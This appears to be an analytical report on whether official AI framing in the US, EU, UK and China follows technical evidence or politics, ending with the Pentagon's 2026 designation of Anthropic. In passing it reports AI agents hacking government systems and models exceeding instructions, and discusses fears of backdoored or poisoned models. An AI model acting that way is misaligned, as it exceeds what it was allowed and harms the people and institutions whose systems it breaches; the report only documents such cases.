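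Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language. They also consider the president's party. The threat-heavy documents mostly date from Trump's first term and the risk-heavy ones from Biden's, but they call that evidence inconclusive. The 2019 report and the 2023 order differ in institution, administration and year, and AI had changed a good deal in between, so comparing the two can't show which of these explains their different language.

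The selection is also a problem, because the government documents were chosen for discussing AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. This suits a comparison of kinds of security language, but it can't show how common such language is in everything the US government publishes about AI. Two of the 25 texts contained no security framing, and a broader search would presumably have found many more such texts.

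Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no figure for coder agreement, although some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they class as threat language the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which calls for treating extinction from AI as a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. Their reading is defensible because extinction is an existential danger. But the statement uses the word "risk" twice, doesn't use "threat", names no opponent, and proposes no particular measure, so a second coder could just as reasonably have called it risk language. Both researchers also work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, and they conclude that risk language makes for better policy. Krippendorff advises against using coders with a stake in the outcome, though their affiliation is not evidence of bias.

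Larger samples are possible. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trained a scoring model on 91 policies and tested it on 883 American public documents from a Georgetown University database. The model scores each text on five subjects, including "safety & security" and "national security". Several experts interviewed for the study said that these two overlap in practice, and the team let one document score on both. This is sensible for comparing bills, but it blurs the distinction that a study of threat and risk language needs. The scores also depend on weights that people chose, such as 25 percent of the safety score for testing and 10 percent for whistleblower protection.

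### Word networks in three jurisdictions

A computer can also do the counting without anyone reading the passages. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) builds networks of terms from official EU, US and Chinese texts dated 2023 to 2025. A program slides a window of 15 tokens (words, or fixed phrases such as "high risk") along the text and links terms that appear in the same window. The paper then uses three measures.

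A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that it is linked to. The published scores fit networks of 50 terms, so the American score of 0.388 for "risk" means it was linked to 19 of the other 49. The highest-scoring terms were "high risk" in the EU, "risk" in the United States, and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in China.

Eigenvector centrality also considers how well connected a term's neighbours are, so a few links to central terms can raise its score more than many links to marginal ones. Guo and Zhang treat the highest-scoring terms as the mechanisms through which each government exercises power. The EU terms are steps in product certification, led by "conformity assessment" (0.455). The US terms are areas of life such as education (0.437), employment and finance (both 0.401), and the Chinese terms concern the generation and labelling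 of content. The US result looks fragile, because "finance" occurs only six times in all the US texts and may score highly only because officials list it alongside education and employment.

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then:

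NPMI(x,y) = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together. In an invented example, "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "testing" in 50, and both in 20. Chance predicts 5 windows with both terms, so they appear together four times as often as expected. The numerator of the formula is log₂ 4 = 2, the denominator is −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.64, and the score is about 0.35.

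| Jurisdiction | Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) |
|---|---|
| EU | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation and auditor (both 0.225) |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude from the neighbouring words that the three governments use "safety" for different things: a product that must not injure anyone, a system that must work reliably, and a social order that must stay stable. They think this explains why agreement on "AI safety" rarely leads to compatible rules.

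The American part of that conclusion rests on very little text. The window moves one token at a time, so a word that occurs once appears in exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows in the US texts, so each seems to occur only once, perhaps in the same list. "Robustness" occurs 31 times in the EU texts. The claim that Americans see safety as an engineering matter may therefore come from a single sentence.

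The Chinese finding has more evidence to support it. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, which requires at least nine occurrences, and *anquan* is in 128 of them (95 percent). In the EU texts, "safety" is in 73 percent of the windows that contain "health". The EU pair still has twice the NPMI, because *anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts (the published figures imply more than a third of all windows) that it would often appear with any word by chance. NPMI is therefore useful for ranking terms within one jurisdiction, but not for comparing scores between jurisdictions.

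Translation distorts the comparison further. The program counts the English words "safety" and "security" separately, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so part of the "fusion" of technical safety and national security that Guo and Zhang attribute to the Chinese state comes from the language. A fairer test would merge the two English words before counting, or have a Chinese reader sort each use of *anquan* by its context. The labels also need care, because a score of 0.402 belongs to "identifiers" in the main results and to "add" in the appendix. Guo and Zhang name only some of the documents they used, such as the EU's AI Act, so nobody can repeat the count.

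*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) closely reads similar material and reaches a different conclusion. It coded 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, under stated rules for inclusion, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Reliability was one of the two strongest areas of agreement. Both countries' documents define it in much the same way, although it is one of the words that supposedly sets American thinking apart.

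The two results are partly compatible, since governments can worry about the same failure but classify it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese state-linked institute that tests models for help with hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American documents treat the same danger as a weapons problem. The studies also had different aims, since Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for common ground while Guo and Zhang tested three hypotheses about difference. Siddiqui and colleagues calculated no agreement score and settled disagreements by discussion, the practice that Krippendorff warns about.

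### From the frame to the reason for it

None of these studies compares official language with a technical baseline. A warning that AI could break into hardened corporate networks unaided would get the same codes in 2019 as in December 2026, though only the later warning fits the evidence available at the time.

Counting the words in a document doesn't explain why the institution chose them. A commission with "national security" in its name would probably write about adversaries whether or not AI gave them an advantage, so its vocabulary is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

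Research on China has an older and more direct account of why officials frame AI as they do. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines official Chinese discourse and argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and rivalry with other great powers make that language persuasive. Zeng also argues that this framing could backfire by turning the industry inward and damaging China's hopes of leading in AI. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applies the argument to ChatGPT, which made Beijing fear losing ground to the United States and losing ideological control at home.

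In *Book Review*, Forsyth sees a contradiction in Zeng's book on Chinese AI, because securitization theory assumes a unified central government while Zeng describes a policy that grew from local initiatives and mainly economic motives. The objection has some force, but a central government that can't simply command local officials and firms has more reason to motivate them by talking about danger.

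A desire to mobilise people can also coexist with real fear, and either would produce the "stability" that clusters around *anquan*. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offer a third possibility, that the balance between control and growth shifts in cycles with Beijing's view of its own technological and economic position. If so, security language should become more or less common as that view changes. Guo and Zhang pooled three years of documents into one network, which hides any such change.

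## Checking timing: do governments change their language when the evidence changes?

A government that follows the evidence should change its language soon after an important finding, and in the direction the finding supports. If politics drives the language, changes should instead follow elections, new ministers, summits and lobbying. Testing these predictions requires dated texts.

### How the test works

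The researcher picks a dated change in official language, such as a new name for an agency. They list the technical findings and the political events of roughly the preceding three months, and ask which list better predicts the timing and direction of the change. If a laboratory reports that its new model is more dangerous than the last one and a minister then drops the word "safety", the evidence could explain the timing of the change but not its direction.

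When a government changes its language soon after a new finding, the timing is weak evidence that it was responding to the finding, because AI news is so frequent. If notable findings arrive at random, four a year on average, the probability that at least one falls in any three-month window is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. A government that ignored the evidence completely would therefore still seem to follow it most of the time. Even if a government that follows the evidence always had a finding in the window, a match would be only 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, times as likely for that government as for one that ignores the evidence. At twelve findings a year, this likelihood ratio would be 1.05. A match on a narrow subject is stronger evidence. If major findings about hacking arrive once a year on average, a new hacking policy would follow one within three months by chance 22 percent of the time, for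 a ratio of about 4.5. Political events are frequent too, so matches with them need the same adjustment.

A stronger test compares governments that can read the same published results, such as those in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing, using each as a control for the others. Suppose that the share of official documents using risk language falls from 60 to 30 percent in one country and from 60 to 55 percent in another. Shared evidence might explain a 5-point drop in both, but the first country's additional 25-point drop needs a local explanation. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both governments see the same evidence and that their language would have changed by the same amount without local causes. It can't rule out that the shared drop had a cause other than evidence, such as a fashion among officials who attend the same summits.

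### Alarm in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

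Sunak had political reasons as well. He wanted Britain to lead on AI regulation, and he had to face an election by January 2025. The British case alone therefore fits both explanations, but other governments moved the same way within eight weeks of each other:

- On September 12 the White House (2023) announced voluntary commitments from eight more companies, presenting them as a way to "manage the risks and harness the benefits" of AI. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists testing before release and sharing information about risks among the promises. President Biden's executive order followed on October 30.
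- On September 13 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament.
- On October 18 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control.

These governments had different election calendars, and China had no competitive election, so a shared cause explains the pattern better than four separate political causes. GPT-4 was real evidence of fast progress, but von der Leyen was repeating a statement by researchers and executives, which is weaker evidence than a test result. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They excluded blogs, books and other unreviewed work, so their review is better evidence about the academic literature than about what officials had seen.

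The four governments were also not independent of one another, since all were preparing for the same summit. China also had a grievance of its own. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before the Chinese initiative appeared, and China objected to such barriers in the initiative. Technical evidence and political motives explain the 2023 shift about equally well.

### The turn away from safety in 2025

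Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had required AI developers to test their systems and report to the government, and the law firm Linklaters read its removal as a sign of lighter regulation. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China, the EU and dozens of other countries signed.

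The change came when the Republican Party, which had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, took office. It made that promise before the election and before the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published on January 29 for that summit. The report described growing capabilities and unresolved disagreement about the risks. Vance's defenders could fairly point out that nearly two years had passed since GPT-4 without the catastrophes some people feared. That is a reason for calmer language, but it doesn't explain why the change came when it did.

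The dates would be harder to interpret without the platform, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on the day of the inauguration. R1 came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost, and that alone might have led an American government to start talking about opportunity and competition.

Some of the shift also started in Europe. France, which had a national AI industry to promote, chose the title "AI Action Summit" in 2024, when Biden was still president. The week of the summit, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, and the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

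American officials stopped talking about AI safety in 2025, but the EU and China only partly followed them. In July, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models that covers biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. In September, Chinese regulators issued a second version of their AI safety framework, which added preventing loss of control to its principles.

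That contrast is the best evidence that national politics caused the American change. But China may not have been following the evidence either. Beijing had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and talk of safety suited a government that wanted to lead one. The EU's language also weakened in November 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It cited competitiveness and unfinished technical standards, not evidence that the systems had become safer.

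Bareis and colleagues instead argue that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris.

### Two renamed institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute's work would stay the same. On June 3, 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

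The timing of both name changes fits a political motive. No finding published in early 2025 suggested that "security" had become a better word than "safety". In the American case, the latest evidence pointed the other way. Less than two weeks before the change, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

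The British name also continued an older trend. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) traces how British officials merged AI policy with cybersecurity after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which some of them called a "Sputnik moment". Muller thinks they relied heavily on the accounts of AI that companies such as OpenAI promoted. If the merger had been under way for two years, Vance's speech may have affected when the name changed more than the decision to change it.

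The British institute kept much of its original work after it was renamed. When it began in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. After the renaming, ministers ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute kept testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its 2026 studies of whether people can still monitor AI systems, and of a model that exceeded its instructions, would also have fit its old name.

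The American institute changed its choice of tests even less. In late 2024 it tested unreleased models' biological and cyber abilities and the strength of their safeguards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's tests as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under a process that began in the Biden administration. The center did add rivals' models. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that it tested DeepSeek and judged it less secure, efficient and accurate than American systems.

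| | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, bias and misinformation | The same dangerous capabilities and loss of control, plus criminal misuse; no focus on bias |
| US institute | Cyber and biological abilities, safeguards | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, plus foreign models |

Coding the tests would show continuity in both countries, except that Britain dropped bias as a subject and the United States took an interest in foreign models. A researcher who coded only the names would record a sharp change in both.

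### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The strongest example of evidence changing a government's language comes from the Trump administration. In December 2025, the president was still promising "dominance across many domains" in his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Then, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network.

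In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from a policy of fast innovation without guardrails. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) presents the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences after models like Mythos exposed shocking vulnerabilities.

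The president and the governing party were the same in December and June, and no national election had taken place in between. That rules out the explanation that worked for 2025. The subject matches as well. In the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". He told agencies to do the following:

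- Develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
- Set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and coordinate the repairs.

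The threshold depends only on hacking ability, not on biological weapons or loss of control, even though CAISI tests for biological weapons risks and Anthropic had published on both. The government picked the area in which a model had just done something new, when it could have picked any danger if it merely wanted to look tough on AI.

The order's terms show political influence. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but cancelled hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), citing reports, attributes the cancellation to concerns raised by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Trump said he feared that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and Tech Policy Press reports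 that the final version cut this to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Sources disagree about how much the order changed. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft, but *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Both drafts already ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The lobbying seems to have shortened the review and delayed the order by twelve days, but the order kept its subject and main mechanisms.

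The official language changed less than the policy. The June order opens with praise for American industry and an attack on burdensome regulation, and still aims for "global AI dominance". It does not contain the word "safety". The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post that denied the government was overseeing AI models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a double frame, in which AI is both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

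The "return" to testing was also partly a matter of presentation. American testing had continued quietly through the year in which officials disparaged safety, and in 2026 they began to publicize it. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024 and never lapsed, though officials renegotiated them to suit the new administration. JBizNews reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the May announcement. It almost certainly did some of them before Mythos, which had come only a few weeks earlier.

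### "Super Intelligence" and the Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to Trump's speech at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation.

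The order does appeal to evidence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes its claim that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use, and that claim is true. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, while the order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that US law already defines as AI. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including email spam filters, so the new name doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

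California offers an unusually clean comparison because state and federal officials had the same public evidence about AI but answered to rival politicians. The day after Trump's order, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

The new name also makes simple word counts misleading, because counts of "superintelligence" in federal documents jump after September 2026 for reasons unrelated to what officials believe about superhuman machines. Merging the two terms won't entirely solve the problem, because agencies adopted the new one unevenly. Three days after the order, the White House website still had the heading "Lead the World in AI", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Giella found both terms on a single State Department page in December.

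On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. All the companies but xAI had signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. The vocabulary had changed completely in three years, but the White House was again asking much the same companies to promise outside scrutiny of their models.

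Technical events could explain the accord. Over the summer, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models. In September Nextgov, which published Robles's (2026) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, had reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau data and tried to hack an Education Department website. Political events could explain the accord equally well, since Coxon's resignation had just made extinction a national topic and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

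| Change | Technical findings beforehand | Political events beforehand | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: risk language at Bletchley and in four capitals | GPT-4; researchers' warnings | Sunak's bid for leadership; summit preparations; chip controls on China | Both |
| February 2025: Vance's speech in Paris | International AI Safety Report; DeepSeek R1 | US election; platform promise of July 2024 | Politics |
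| February 2025: UK institute renamed | None that favoured the new name | Vance's speech; older merger of AI and cyber policy | Politics |
| June 2025: US institute renamed | Stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | New administration | Politics |
| September 2025: China adds loss of control | More capable models, including Chinese ones | Bid to lead global AI governance | Both |
| November 2025: EU proposes to delay AI Act rules | None showing lower risk | Worries about competitiveness; late standards | Politics |
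| June 2026: US order on frontier models | Mythos and its hacking results | Pressure from industry and Sacks | Evidence for date and subject, politics for terms |
| September 2026: "Super Intelligence" | General progress, no single finding | UN speech; online poll | Neither for the date; politics for the cheerful tone |
| September 2026: White House Accord | Break-ins by AI agents | Public alarm; coming midterms | Both |

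### Where the dates mislead

The nine cases are a small sample, and they aren't all independent. Vance's speech and the American renaming both followed from the same election, and the British renaming may have followed from it indirectly. Counting the "politics" rows would therefore exaggerate how often politics explains a change in language.

Officials also learn things before the public does. In the encryption scare of December 2026, the National Security Agency called for speed before the companies had publicly confirmed their findings. Someone applying the timing test on December 2 would have found no new evidence and suspected a political motive. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a government can hint at secret evidence it doesn't have. The only remedy is to revise the verdict once the evidence becomes public, which can take decades because some briefings stay secret that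 long.

Delays between evidence and policy make timing hard to interpret even when everything is public. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025 because the AI Act, agreed in late 2023, had set a timetable for it, so comparing it with the findings of spring 2025 would be misleading. For a law or code, the relevant evidence is usually what the drafters had in front of them, while a speech can respond to last week's news. The June 2026 order falls somewhere in between. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that it followed months of internal deliberation about technology regulation, some of which may have begun before Mythos. If so, the model mainly helped settle a debate that was already under way.

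Governments don't all see the same evidence either, which makes them weaker controls for one another. Britain's institute tested Mythos directly, while a government without access had to rely on what others published. Governments also choose which risks their institutes study, so the evidence that later appears to drive policy can result from a political decision.

### What a proper study would need

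Statisticians have a standard method for this kind of question, the interrupted time series. It measures something at regular intervals before and after an event and asks whether the later values depart from the earlier trend. For official language the basic equation would be:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Yₜ is the share of AI passages that coders classify as describing a threat in month t. T is the month of the event, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The term a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is the jump at the event, d is any change in the slope, and eₜ is random variation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share was rising by 1 point a month and reached 30 percent in March 2026. If it stood at 40 percent in May, comparing the two months would suggest that Mythos added 10 points. The existing trend predicts 32 percent for May, so the departure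 from the trend is 8 points.

The researcher would need several years of monthly texts from each government, all coded under one set of rules. Coders should work without seeing dates or model names, since a name like "Mythos" reveals that a text dates from April 2026 or later. Someone else should fix the list of technical and political events in advance. The analysis should also account for the similarity between one month's language and the last, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. The researcher can check the method by running the same analysis on dates when nothing happened. If it finds jumps there too, it is picking up noise.

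None of the coding studies by Guo and Zhang, Siddiqui and colleagues, or Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells is an interrupted time series. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, could supply part of the material for one, since it records what each document covers and when governments proposed and enacted it. Its entry for the June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), still had a machine-written summary that an editor had not yet reviewed, so a researcher should code the original texts rather than the summaries. Speeches such as Vance's would have to come from elsewhere.

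The release of Mythos would be difficult to study even with perfect data. By December 2026, only eight months had passed since then. The June order and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models came within ten days of each other, so monthly figures can't separate them. The new official vocabulary appeared in the sixth month, and the midterm elections followed in the eighth.

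## Comparing stated reasons with conduct: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Timing can suggest that an official had a political motive, but it is weak evidence of whether the official believed the warning. Conduct is better evidence, which is why Floyd compared the Clinton administrations' words with their actions. Judges make the same comparison when someone claims that the government's stated reason for a decision is a pretext. Unlike scholars, judges can also make officials hand over documents.

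In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. One court concluded that the security reasons looked like a pretext, and the other found that the department had ample grounds.

### How judges test a stated reason

American judges normally defer to agencies and overturn a decision only if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". In 2019 the Supreme Court used that standard against a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a case about adding a citizenship question to the census, it rejected a reason that was "incongruent with what the record reveals about the agency's priorities and decisionmaking process". Five kinds of evidence help a judge to spot such a mismatch:

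- **Words from the time.** What officials wrote while deciding counts for more than what their lawyers argue later.
- **The order of events.** A risk assessment written after a decision can't have caused it.
- **Fit.** A measure should cover the stated danger and not reach far beyond it.
- **Similar cases.** An official who fears some feature of a product should worry about every supplier whose product has it.
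- **Inconsistent conduct.** Some actions make no sense if the fear is real.

No single piece of evidence settles whether a stated reason is the real one. The Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that an agency may start with a preferred outcome, partly because the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. In a 2026 case about an executive order on federal unions, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to infer retaliation from hostile talking points, because the government would have issued the order anyway.

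That last question matters most when a plaintiff alleges punishment for speech. Once the plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have. Whether a frame follows the evidence depends on a similar question.

### From contract to blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance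 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on January 9, 2026, in the department's new AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

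Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

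Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and described the company as woke and radically left-wing. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

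### The memo and the calendar

The government's whole rationale is in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who later called fears of AI extinction a "doom loop". He dated it Monday, March 2, one business day after Trump and Hegseth announced their orders, so it can't have informed two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. It preceded the third by a day. Judge Lin inferred that officials wrote it to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already reached. The file contains one earlier assessment, a contractor's preliminary report of February 26, but it came after Hegseth's threat and provides no evidence for the risks he cited.

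The department had worked with Anthropic for about two years without documenting any supply chain concern about the company. The first mention of one came after the press had reported the contract dispute. Officials do sometimes have to act first and write up their reasons later, but that explanation would be more convincing here if anyone in the department had recorded a worry about sabotage earlier.

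Michael wrote that during the negotiations Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat." He gave four reasons: Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had sought an approval role in operational decisions, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. None of these describes a change in the software. The third is public criticism of the government, which the Constitution protects, and Lin treated that reason as direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive.

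The choice of author was also irregular, because the department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. He said that a reorganisation in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. Even if it had, the department's only risk assessor was a party to the dispute, since he was also negotiating the contract with Amodei.

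### No route for sabotage

The memo's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Michael did not explain how the company would get access to the model to do this. He also warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic's head of public sector work said in a declaration that the company gives the military a finished version of the model and afterwards can't alter it, shut it down or read what users type into it. According to the declaration, the model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it. The witness has a stake in the dispute, but the government did not rebut this evidence even though it had good reason to.

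The government changed its argument instead. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the department feared Anthropic might supply a poisoned version of Claude in the future.

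That fear is more plausible than the first, since tests can miss hidden behaviour. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and rivals' models are opaque too. The government argued that Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted the company, and the department based much of that distrust on the company's public statements.

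Past practice offers little to compare with. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of the legal powers involved, in September 2025.

### A measure much wider than the danger

A department that fears sabotage of its weapons and intelligence systems would remove the suspect software from those systems, but Trump's order applied to every federal agency. The Federal Housing Finance Agency was among those that said they were complying. As written, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government conceded that no law authorised this ban and didn't defend it in court.

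The department could also have stopped buying Claude, which Anthropic accepted it was free to do. The law that Hegseth invoked requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures.

Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude, which seems odd if Anthropic might sabotage it at any moment. This apparent mismatch is weaker evidence, though, because removing software in a hurry can also endanger an operation. Even an official who really feared sabotage might have allowed time.

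### Conduct that a real fear would rule out

Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential three days before he announced that it was a threat. Judge Lin found the two positions inconsistent. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes distrust more worrying. Still, an official who expected a company to sabotage its software would be unlikely to force it to supply that software without restrictions. Both actions make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic to sign.

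On March 2, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Departments often contradict themselves because different people work on the same problem, but Michael wrote both documents, so this contradiction is harder to explain away than the earlier evidence.

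The government argued that the email helped its case, because officials who wanted to punish speech would have broken off negotiations. Lin concluded instead that officials were negotiating privately while making a public example of the company, and that they would probably have made a deal quietly once the punishment was over.

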